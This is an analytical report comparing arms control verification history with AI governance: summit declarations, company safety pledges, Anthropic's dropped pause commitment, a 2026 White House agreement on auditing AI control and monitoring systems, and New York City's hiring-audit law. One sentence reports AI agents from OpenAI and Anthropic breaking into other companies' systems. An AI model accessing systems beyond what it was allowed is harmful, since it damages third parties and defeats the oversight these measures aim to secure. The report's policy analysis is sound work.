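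Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing useful in war, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however strong the temptation. Their proof assumes that periods are short, so that a state cannot arm much before its rival reacts. In the example, once the chance of success in a single period passes about 51%, even certain detection comes too late. Assuming short periods is reasonable for battleships, which took years to build, but doubtful for weapons that a state could finish before anyone responded.

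### Iraq, 1990–2003

Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove it out the next year. UN Security Council Resolution 687 then required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. As the Arms Control Association explains, the resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq, linked the lifting of sanctions to disarmament, and left open the use of force. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear programme, and a new UN body called UNSCOM inspected the rest. On paper, this regime had outside inspectors, powers to obtain information, a reward for disarming and a penalty for refusing.

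A deal to disarm Iraq needed strong inspections, because Iraq was good at hiding things and American intelligence could not have policed the deal by itself. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had concealed how far its nuclear programme had advanced. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma* recounts that Iraq destroyed its banned weapons secretly in the summer of 1991, so inspectors could not confirm that they were gone. Iraq also went on hiding parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one. Outsiders learned of these only in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

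To confirm that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended, inspectors had to investigate the Special Security Office, which had been in charge of concealing them. The same office protected Saddam. Inspectors also wanted to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work but were also his homes. Meanwhile, the United States was running a covert campaign to help his opponents overthrow him.

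Coe and Vaynman draw on the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who studied captured Iraqi records. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On tapes of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to the palaces, the security office or similar sites. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

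An international inspectorate can in principle avoid this problem by telling the other side only whether a state is complying. But the inspected state has to trust the inspectorate to keep everything else secret, and Iraq had good reason not to trust UNSCOM.

The UN withdrew its inspectors from Iraq in December 1998. The Security Council replaced the inspection body, UNSCOM, a year later, but inspections did not resume until November 2002. In the meantime, US intelligence agencies had little direct evidence about Iraq's weapons. In 2002 they concluded that Iraq was still pursuing them, but this was almost entirely presumption, since they expected a country skilled at concealment to leave few traces. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Kerr reported in *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* that Charles Duelfer, who led the later part of the search for weapons, testified that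 Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war.

The inspections had therefore helped to disarm Iraq without convincing other governments that it was disarmed. MERIP's *A Case for Concern Not a Case for War* (2003), published two months before the invasion, argued that inspections had worked if the aim was to keep Iraq's capacity for such weapons acceptably low. But verification failed, and Coe and Vaynman give a good explanation of why. Their explanation fits the pattern of sites Iraq obstructed, and the tapes show that Iraqi leaders were thinking about this danger.

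They also claim that, without the danger to Saddam's security, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections, the United States would have been satisfied, and there would have been no war. This is much less certain. The United States invaded even though inspectors had been back in Iraq in the last months before the war and had entered presidential sites without finding an active weapons programme. Duelfer later called Iraq's readmission of the inspectors a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles, according to PBS (2004).

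By then, even Iraqi cooperation could look like deceit. US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN about an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander ordered another to remove references to nerve agents. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* describes a later Pentagon study, which found that American intelligence had misread this exchange as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

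Whether better inspections could have prevented the Iraq War depends on why the United States fought it. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides scholars into two schools. The security school holds that the Bush administration mainly wanted to remove a threat from Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists. The hegemony school holds that the purpose was to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, even the most thorough inspections could not have removed the motive for war.

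Iraq may also have had little to gain from cooperating. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes a leadership that could not get sanctions lifted by either revealing more or continuing to deny. The American policy of regime change made a reward even less likely, though MERIP notes that no other member of the Security Council officially shared that policy. In the model, the surplus from a deal cannot deter cheating if the state expects none of it. Braut-Hegghammer adds that the Iraqi leadership had trouble controlling its subordinates. In August 1995 Saddam ordered full cooperation with the inspectors, but officials kept acting as if they had something to hide.

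Saddam may not have wanted a permanent deal in any case. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* that he wanted sanctions to end while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons. The penalties for obstruction were also weak. In *The Foreign Service Journal* (2010), a former American official describes Iraqis delaying inspectors for an hour or two while others cleared a site, and says they risked only continued sanctions and very limited strikes.

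The model fits Iraq imperfectly. It predicts that a state will arm if there is no deal, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 without one. It also assumes that a monitoring state never sees false signs of arming, but the United States did in 2002. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would only make deals harder to sustain. That is probably true, but it means that Iraq needed both inspectors who would catch it if it cheated and a way to convince a suspicious rival that it wasn't cheating.

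### Deals that worked with few inspectors or none

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size, guns and total tonnage of large warships without providing for inspection. Battleships were enormous and took years to build, usually in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. British naval officials thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships and the size of their guns. Small excesses in tonnage, like those of the Japanese cruiser and the American carriers, could escape notice, but they mattered little to the balance of power. The treaties restrained the great powers' spending on large warships until the mid-1930s, when Japan abandoned them.

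The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but failed to agree on any. Conscription could turn civilians into soldiers quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as Allied officials had done in defeated Germany. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. It feared that if inspectors revealed this, France would stop believing Britain's promise to help against a German attack. The appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* finds little evidence in the records for another explanation, that governments were more willing to limit offensive weapons than defensive ones. The negotiators could not agree on which weapons were offensive.

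In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' nuclear missiles and bombers, with inspectors on each other's territory. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections either. In 1972 the two governments signed SALT I, the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, and neither side had to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites. Satellites could count missile silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers.

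Besides satellites, two other things had changed by 1972. The Soviet Union had largely caught up with the United States in weapons, whereas a freeze in 1964 would have left it with fewer. Its military missiles had also become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s they used the same boosters and launch sites as the Soviet space programme, but by the end of the decade they stood in hardened silos while space rockets launched from well-known centres. Comparing two negotiations cannot show how much each change mattered, but the negotiators chose to limit what they could count by satellite, which suggests that detection shaped the deal.

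The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed inspectors because it banned a class of land-based missiles on mobile launchers, which often moved at night, when satellites could lose them. In the early 1980s the United States had asked for the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors might learn in return about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Some of them mocked the plan as the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it seemed to let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory.

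One Soviet plant made the SS-25 missile, which the treaty allowed, and had also made the banned SS-20, which looked almost the same from outside. Opening every missile canister to check would have exposed the SS-25's secrets. The two missiles had the same first stage but different second stages, so American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage through the closed canister. Inspectors would stay outside the plant and scan what came out.

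Soviet leaders also came to think that inspections would do less harm than they had feared. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the general staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The politicians overruled him because they thought revealing this would embarrass the army but not help the United States in a war.

Vaynman's book suggests a further reason for the INF Treaty. American officials could not tell whether Mikhail Gorbachev's new leadership meant to cooperate, and Soviet advisers noticed that President Reagan was in political trouble at home. She argues that this uncertainty made a deal more likely. States that are sure their rival will cheat do not negotiate, but once they begin to doubt it, they may take the risk if inspections are strict enough. Her account helps explain why the deal came when it did, and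 it is compatible with the view that the scanner helped the two governments agree on inspections.

In all these successful deals, each government could expect to notice a large violation before it did much harm. Only the INF Treaty let foreign officials onto a party's territory to check. These cases suggest that a deal may require some way to detect violations, but that it does not require on-site inspection. The evidence is limited, since Coe and Vaynman chose a few prominent cases from about 225 agreements. Their model also allows for deals without monitoring when cheating brings little gain.

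Better sensors do not always make inspection more acceptable, as Vaynman explains in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. A satellite creates no new danger, because it would be watching with or without a treaty. A device inside a factory may collect more than it should, so the inspected state needs to know exactly what it records. American experts had to explain the scanner used to verify the INF Treaty to their Soviet counterparts, who later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than agreed. Limits on what a device records cannot protect every secret. If a state must show that none of its bases holds a banned weapon, it has to say where its bases are, which gives its rival a list of targets.

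### Telling military from civilian use

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later asked why some technologies are much harder to control than others. They sorted technologies along two dimensions. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how closely a rival has to look. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets a close look would expose. They applied these dimensions to 24 weapons technologies, dividing some into periods to make 29 cases.

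| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships: limits that each side checked with its own intelligence |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: a treaty with inspections of civilian plants | Biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970, cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

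The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors need to go inside. But nuclear plants are separate from most other activity, so an inspector there learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Many governments therefore accepted IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of the table a "dead zone". Satellites entered it in the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it, and armed forces and businesses were starting to use satellites for many purposes. The superpowers tried three times to ban anti-satellite weapons, in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. Bad relations alone cannot explain this, because the same two governments signed the SALT II missile agreement in 1979 and the INF Treaty in 1987. The Reagan administration may also have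 been reluctant to limit weapons in space because it wanted to develop missile defences. AI data centres seem to belong in the dead zone as well, since the same chips can do civilian and military work, although the buildings are large enough to find.

Vaynman and Volpe graded the technologies by their own judgement, using the histories of the same negotiations they wanted to explain. Only two of the 29 cases fall in the most favourable group and five in the dead zone, so one or two different grades would change the pattern. Biological weapons are also an exception to the pattern, because they fall in the dead zone but states agreed to ban them.

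### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it allows work on dangerous germs for medicine and defence. A vaccine plant can use much the same fermenters as a weapons plant, and a small quantity of a germ can be militarily useful, so an observer outside can rarely tell which kind of plant it is. Yet the convention provides for no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, could veto any action.

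The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but no proof, and learned how large the programme was only after scientists began defecting in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

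Vaynman and Volpe argue that the convention supports their theory because its lack of verification made it a flawed institution. They are partly right, since the Soviet programme shows what can happen when a state is strongly tempted to cheat and has little fear of discovery. But their theory was meant to explain whether states can reach agreements, and in this case states did reach one. If an agreement in the dead zone counts as support whenever it is weak, the theory becomes hard to refute.

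A better explanation for the Biological Weapons Convention may be that some governments thought they were giving up very little. The United States had renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969, before the negotiations finished. It already had nuclear weapons, and many of its officials doubted that germs would be useful in war. In Coe and Vaynman's model, governments can reach a deal with little or no monitoring if they would gain little by cheating. American restraint under the convention is therefore weak evidence about what would restrain a government that wanted the weapons.

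From 1995, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to verify compliance. The 2001 draft required states to declare relevant laboratories and plants, and it allowed for visits and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said that it would not catch cheats and that visits could reveal biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

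Critics attributed the decision to politics. George W. Bush's administration distrusted many international agreements, and in the same year it rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and announced it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. American drug companies had lobbied against intrusive visits. Several other governments also objected to the draft, including over export controls, so it might have failed even with American support.

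The administration's distrust of treaties helps explain why it rejected the whole draft so abruptly, but not why the United States had resisted inspections before Bush took office. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whom Coe and Vaynman quote, write that the United States gave up a chance to obtain routine inspections of Russian biodefence sites in the 1990s, "primarily to protect its own biodefense program". By then it had discovered the Soviet programme and was still unsure whether Russia had shut all of it down.

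Negotiators overcame companies' concern about trade secrets in a similar case. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows inspections of commercial chemical plants and limits what inspectors can see to protect industrial secrets. But chemical weapons usually require more material than biological ones, which makes violations easier to find, and chemical weapons have few connections to other military work. An equally limited inspection of a biological laboratory would probably miss more.

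Adding inspectors to the original convention would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union refused intrusive inspections on its own territory until the late 1980s, so if other governments had insisted on them in 1972, there would probably have been no convention. After 1992 Russia admitted American and British teams to some former Biopreparat sites under a separate agreement with both countries, but it kept them out of its military laboratories, and the visits soon stopped.

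## International AI declarations and company safety pledges

Most of the AI declarations that governments have signed since 2023 contain little that an inspector could check. Governments have therefore rarely debated what inspectors could see, a question that arms control negotiators argued about for years. AI companies have made more specific promises, some with deadlines, but with no penalties for breaking them.

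### What the declarations obliged anyone to do

Governments have held four large AI summits, each of which produced a joint text.

| Text | Who adopted it | What they agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Study the risks of frontier models together and meet again |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Work on shared thresholds for severe risk |
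| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US and UK | Pursue broad priorities such as wider access and sustainability |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations | Follow principles of inclusive, human-centred AI |

None of these texts is legally binding. The Seoul statement came closest to a promise that outsiders could check. Ministers agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to discuss proposals at the Paris summit. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds. In November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a smaller meeting that produced another declaration, the Paris Call. It still had no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

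The Paris Call asks for more than the summit texts did. Its full wording, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting their models down, including during training and internal use. But developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with existing practices, so a company could comply with this part without changing anything. On serious incidents, the signatories only recognise the value of exploring whether a new way of cooperating would help.

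The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including the UK, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc lists six governments and ten companies. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text was too weak.

### Floridi's diagnosis

Lawyers call non-binding rules like these soft law. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026), the philosopher Luciano Floridi divides soft law into two kinds. *Iterative* soft law prepares the way for binding rules. For example, decades of non-binding privacy frameworks shaped the content of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. *Substitutive* soft law takes the place of binding rules and lets politicians point to a declaration as proof that they are dealing with the problem.

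Floridi suggests four signs by which a negotiator could tell the two apart while a text is still in draft:

- a sunset clause or a review mechanism;
- a statement that the text prepares for a binding one, with a timeline;
- specific responsibilities for identifiable actors;
- some monitoring or reporting, however slight.

He thinks a text with none of these four signs is almost certainly substitutive. Even a text with all of them can still have no effect if politicians lose interest. He classes all four summit texts as substitutive, along with UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. UNESCO's text and the New Delhi Declaration show none of the signs. He makes a partial exception for the AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, because the OECD already had a system for members to review one another.

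Some of these scores look harsh. UNESCO's recommendation has a section on monitoring and evaluation, and UNESCO asks member states to report on what they have done. The Seoul summit would also score higher if one counted the commitments companies made there, which named the companies and set a deadline. Floridi mentions those commitments but scores the ministers' statement instead.

More broadly, he argues that each new declaration weakens the next. He compares this to inflation, in which printing more money without producing more goods makes each note worth less. He also compares it to Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, except that the danger from AI is real each time, and listeners learn that nobody will act on the warning. People stop paying attention, and their distrust spreads to other institutions. Companies keep signing because signing does them no harm and refusing looks bad,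 but they have no new reason to change what they do.

Floridi's evidence comes partly from research on warnings, which found that people respond less after repeated alarms with no consequences. He also cites the technology industry's attempts to regulate itself between 2004 and 2019. Companies wrote codes of conduct and set up ethics boards, some of which Floridi advised or joined. He concludes that none of them really changed decisions at the top, and that change came from binding European laws.

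A simple calculation shows how credibility could drain away, and also where the argument is open to doubt. Suppose a company thinks it equally likely that governments are serious about binding rules and that they are not. If they are serious, each declaration has a 50% chance of producing a binding rule before the next one. If they are not, it has no chance. After four declarations and no binding rule, the probability that the governments are serious is

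0.5⁴ / (0.5⁴ + 1) ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. But serious governments may simply be slow. If the chance per declaration is only 10%, the result is 0.9⁴ / (0.9⁴ + 1), or about 40%, and the company has learned rather little. Nuclear governance was slow in this way. The first atomic bombs fell in 1945, the IAEA followed in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The four AI summits took place within 27 months.

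Floridi anticipates this reply and answers that AI changes in months, so institutions have far less time to catch up, and that the most powerful governments and companies benefit from keeping the rules scattered and weak. The first answer is a good reason to worry about delay, but it doesn't show that the declarations caused any. The second is more serious, since it would mean that waiting does not help. But it attributes the problem to the interests of these governments and companies, which would presumably be the same if the Bletchley Declaration had never been signed.

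### Testing the diagnosis

Floridi says that evidence that successive declarations made binding agreements more likely would prove him wrong. The EU AI Act is the obvious candidate. It drew on principles from AI4People, a project that Floridi led, and then from an expert group that advised the European Commission, to which he also belonged. Neither set of principles came with a timetable for legislation, and nor did the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, an ancestor of the GDPR. Floridi calls his four signs, which include a timeline, necessary but not sufficient. These cases refute that claim for the timeline, because binding law followed without one. The lack of a timeline may still be a useful warning sign.

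The AI Act does less to weaken Floridi's main argument, because the EU had a legislature that could turn principles into law and no such body exists for the world. Floridi writes that a dominant regulator, a specific event that prompted action and a well-defined subject made the European path possible in data protection. The same explanation fits the OECD exception. Officials could apply the OECD's principles through peer review, and EU lawmakers adopted a definition of AI close to the OECD's. Both cases suggest that soft law has practical effects when an institution already exists to act on it.

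The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty. It is evidence that international principles on AI can become law. However, it gives governments wide discretion over how they deal with private companies. Negotiations also began before the Bletchley summit, so little of the treaty can be credited to the summits.

Floridi's theory explains the refusals less well. If signing has no downside and refusing looks bad, one would expect the US and UK to have signed in Paris in 2025, and Google and Meta to have signed the Paris Call. Perhaps they refused because they expected the texts to matter, at least as precedents. Refusing may also have been popular with the audiences they cared about, in which case the refusals are weak evidence that the texts matter.

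The best argument for soft law is that when nobody knows which risks will matter, a binding rule may fix the wrong thing in place, as compute thresholds may already have done. A declaration also takes only months to write and can bring in governments that would reject a treaty. Governments at the Bletchley summit also commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, which was more useful than the summit's declaration because negotiators would need a shared account of the evidence before they could agree on binding limits. Floridi accepts much of this and has defended soft law before, but he thinks that in AI its drawbacks now outweigh its benefits.

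The main harm he sees in declarations is a false sense of protection, which he calls the *governance illusion*. Declarations take up campaigners' and experts' time, and let politicians answer demands for regulation by saying that work is in progress. One of his examples is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used an unlawful method of averaging incomes to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. He notes that it happened in a country that had adopted AI ethics principles. But Robodebt began several years before Australia published those principles in November 2019, the same month the government abandoned the averaging method, so the principles could hardly have led anyone to accept the scheme.

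To show that declarations displaced binding rules, Floridi would need a case where such rules were achievable and a declaration was adopted instead. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, gives reasons to doubt that there was such a case internationally. It argues that the US has no incentive to restrain its companies through international agreements when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. If that is right, the summit declarations, though weak, displaced very little.

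### What companies promised, and whether they did it

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), reprinted by HSToday. Apple joined in 2024. The commitments in the fact sheet include testing the security of AI systems before release, partly with independent experts, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what the companies' models can and cannot do.

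At the time, the newsletter report *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* suggested that the companies might already be doing most of what they had pledged. In the treaty scholars' terms, the pledges were shallow. But the White House called them a bridge to government action, and some action followed. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reversal fits Floridi's warning that a promising text can fail when political support disappears.

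In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani used a detailed scoring sheet based on the eight commitments to grade all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

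A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a pledge. The company might still have kept it, for example by guarding its model weights well without disclosing how. The study doesn't compare signatories with companies that did not sign, or with the same companies before they signed, so it can't establish whether the pledges changed anything. It does show how little outsiders could learn. There was no agreement on what a company must disclose to prove that it had kept its pledges.

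At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, defining the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Several had not published a framework when the Paris summit opened in February 2025, and they faced no penalty. Twelve companies eventually had frameworks, including some that joined the commitments after Seoul.

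Lily Stelling and colleagues graded those twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%, so the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Still, the most common gaps concerned the central promise made in Seoul. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would tolerate or specify what capabilities would make them pause development, which makes it hard to show that a company has exceeded its limits.

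### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made a clearer commitment than most companies. From 2023, its policy was to pause the training or release of more capable models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Its new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what others do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and adds regular public reports on risk.

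Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. The careful developer would also lose access to the most capable models, which it needs for safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone.

Critics answered that a promise to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company, and that Anthropic gave up its promise at just that point. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Painter also saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

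The old promise was weaker than it sounded, because a 2024 version allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The new policy greatly expanded that exception.

Anthropic's stated reason describes a prisoners' dilemma and implies that the company would accept a pause if its competitors also had to pause. Outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether this is true, because a company that only wanted to protect its market position would have an incentive to say the same. A rule that bound all the leading developers would remove this justification, whether or not it is sincere.

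### The White House agreement of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a one-page document with President Trump, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Pressure had been growing since OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* carries a Reuters summary of the terms, under which each company should:

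- hire an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether its control and monitoring systems work as intended;
- give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing those systems and receiving the auditors' reports;
- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, so that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- set up an internal team to check that all these controls work.

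Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Asked about dangerous uses, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Duball pointed out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump had left out the Federal Trade Commission. That omission matters because the commission has perhaps the best chance of any American agency of making a voluntary pledge enforceable. It can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false public promise may count as deception.

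The audits are the most substantial part of the agreement, but their design limits them. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a company that sets itself weak requirements can pass by meeting them. The company chooses and pays the auditor, who reports to its board. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the audits but wanted the auditors to report to a federal agency, which would give the government information it does not get under the agreement. The public also cannot easily judge the government's own checks. In August the White House declined to publish the framework for evaluating AI models that it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

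On 3 December officials and the six companies added deadlines. The companies agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying they will also "aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance by the end of January. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but most of the earlier texts did not allow such a check.

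With these additions, the agreement has named responsibilities, a form of monitoring and an early review, which are three of Floridi's four signs. It lacks only the fourth, a route to binding law. Yet Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. An agreement can therefore show most of Floridi's signs and still be substitutive, because the missing one may matter more than the other three.

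The agreement's supporters see self-regulation as its purpose. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulatory standard, but listed questions it leaves open. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump, argued that existing security laws punish negligent companies. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done.

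### Missing penalties or missing interest

The international declarations seem to have had weak results mainly because countries lacked a shared interest, rather than because the texts were unenforceable, as every text in this sequence was. If the Bletchley Declaration had included penalties, the US and China would probably not have signed it, leaving a stricter text that bound fewer of the countries that matter. Even the mild Paris Call went ahead without either of them. The missing penalties reflected the lack of shared interest, as they did in the tanker regime, where easier procedures for changing the rules produced only very weak changes.

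Interests can shift, however. Chatham House thinks durable international rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than cooperating. Floridi also thinks narrow agreements on catastrophic risks are possible, because even rivals would like to avoid those risks.

Company pledges differ from international declarations because a government can bind a company without its consent. The American pledges carried no penalties because two administrations chose to ask for promises and Congress has not agreed on a law. For company pledges, the lack of enforcement probably did some harm of its own. A penalty for missing the Seoul deadline would likely have produced more frameworks on time, though perhaps ones with little substance. A duty to pause that bound every company would have answered the objection Anthropic gave for abandoning its own commitment to pause.

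Enforcement alone would not have been enough, because the studies of company pledges found very little that an outsider could check. California and the EU have since made some of these pledges legal duties for developers, so it is becoming possible to see how much difference the law makes.

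## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires software used to screen job applicants and candidates for promotion to be tested, and the results to be published. A city agency is in charge of it, and violations carry fines. The same month, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models and report publicly on them, but those promises were not legally binding.

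### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. A program that ranks applicants by how well their cover letters match the job could qualify, but one that searches for people who have not yet applied does not.

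The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also notify candidates who live in the city and tell them which characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must include instructions for requesting a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces these rules.

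The main thing an auditor calculates is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50, 35, 40 and 50 of them. Men advance at a rate of 90 in 200, or 45%, and women at 85 in 200, or 42.5%. The impact ratio for women is therefore

42.5 / 45 ≈ 0.94

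The ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants is also 0.94. But Black women advance at 35%, while Black men and white women advance at 50%, so the ratio for Black women is only 0.70. This is why auditors have to report combinations of sex and race. When a tool gives only scores, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median.

Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.70 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

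When a group is small, a single selection can change the ratio substantially. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which is statistically sensible but can exclude the smallest groups from the results. Audits need only cover race and sex, not age. The first American case of algorithmic hiring bias, which iTutorGroup settled for $365,000 in 2023, concerned software that rejected older applicants.

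The city does not approve auditors, though it bars those with a financial interest in the employer or the software vendor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### The search for published audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for these audits and notices in autumn 2023, as a job seeker might. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Most of the 391 employers had recently hired Cornell graduates or ran large internship programmes, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers checked the students' findings and then emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

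Of the 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 advertising jobs in New York, the figures were 14 and 12. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants, but the law requires employers to publish their audits.

The search took place about four months after enforcement began, so some employers may just have been slow. The number of audits grew. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports 19 in the first six months, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 public reports by early November 2024, which is still very few for the largest city in the United States.

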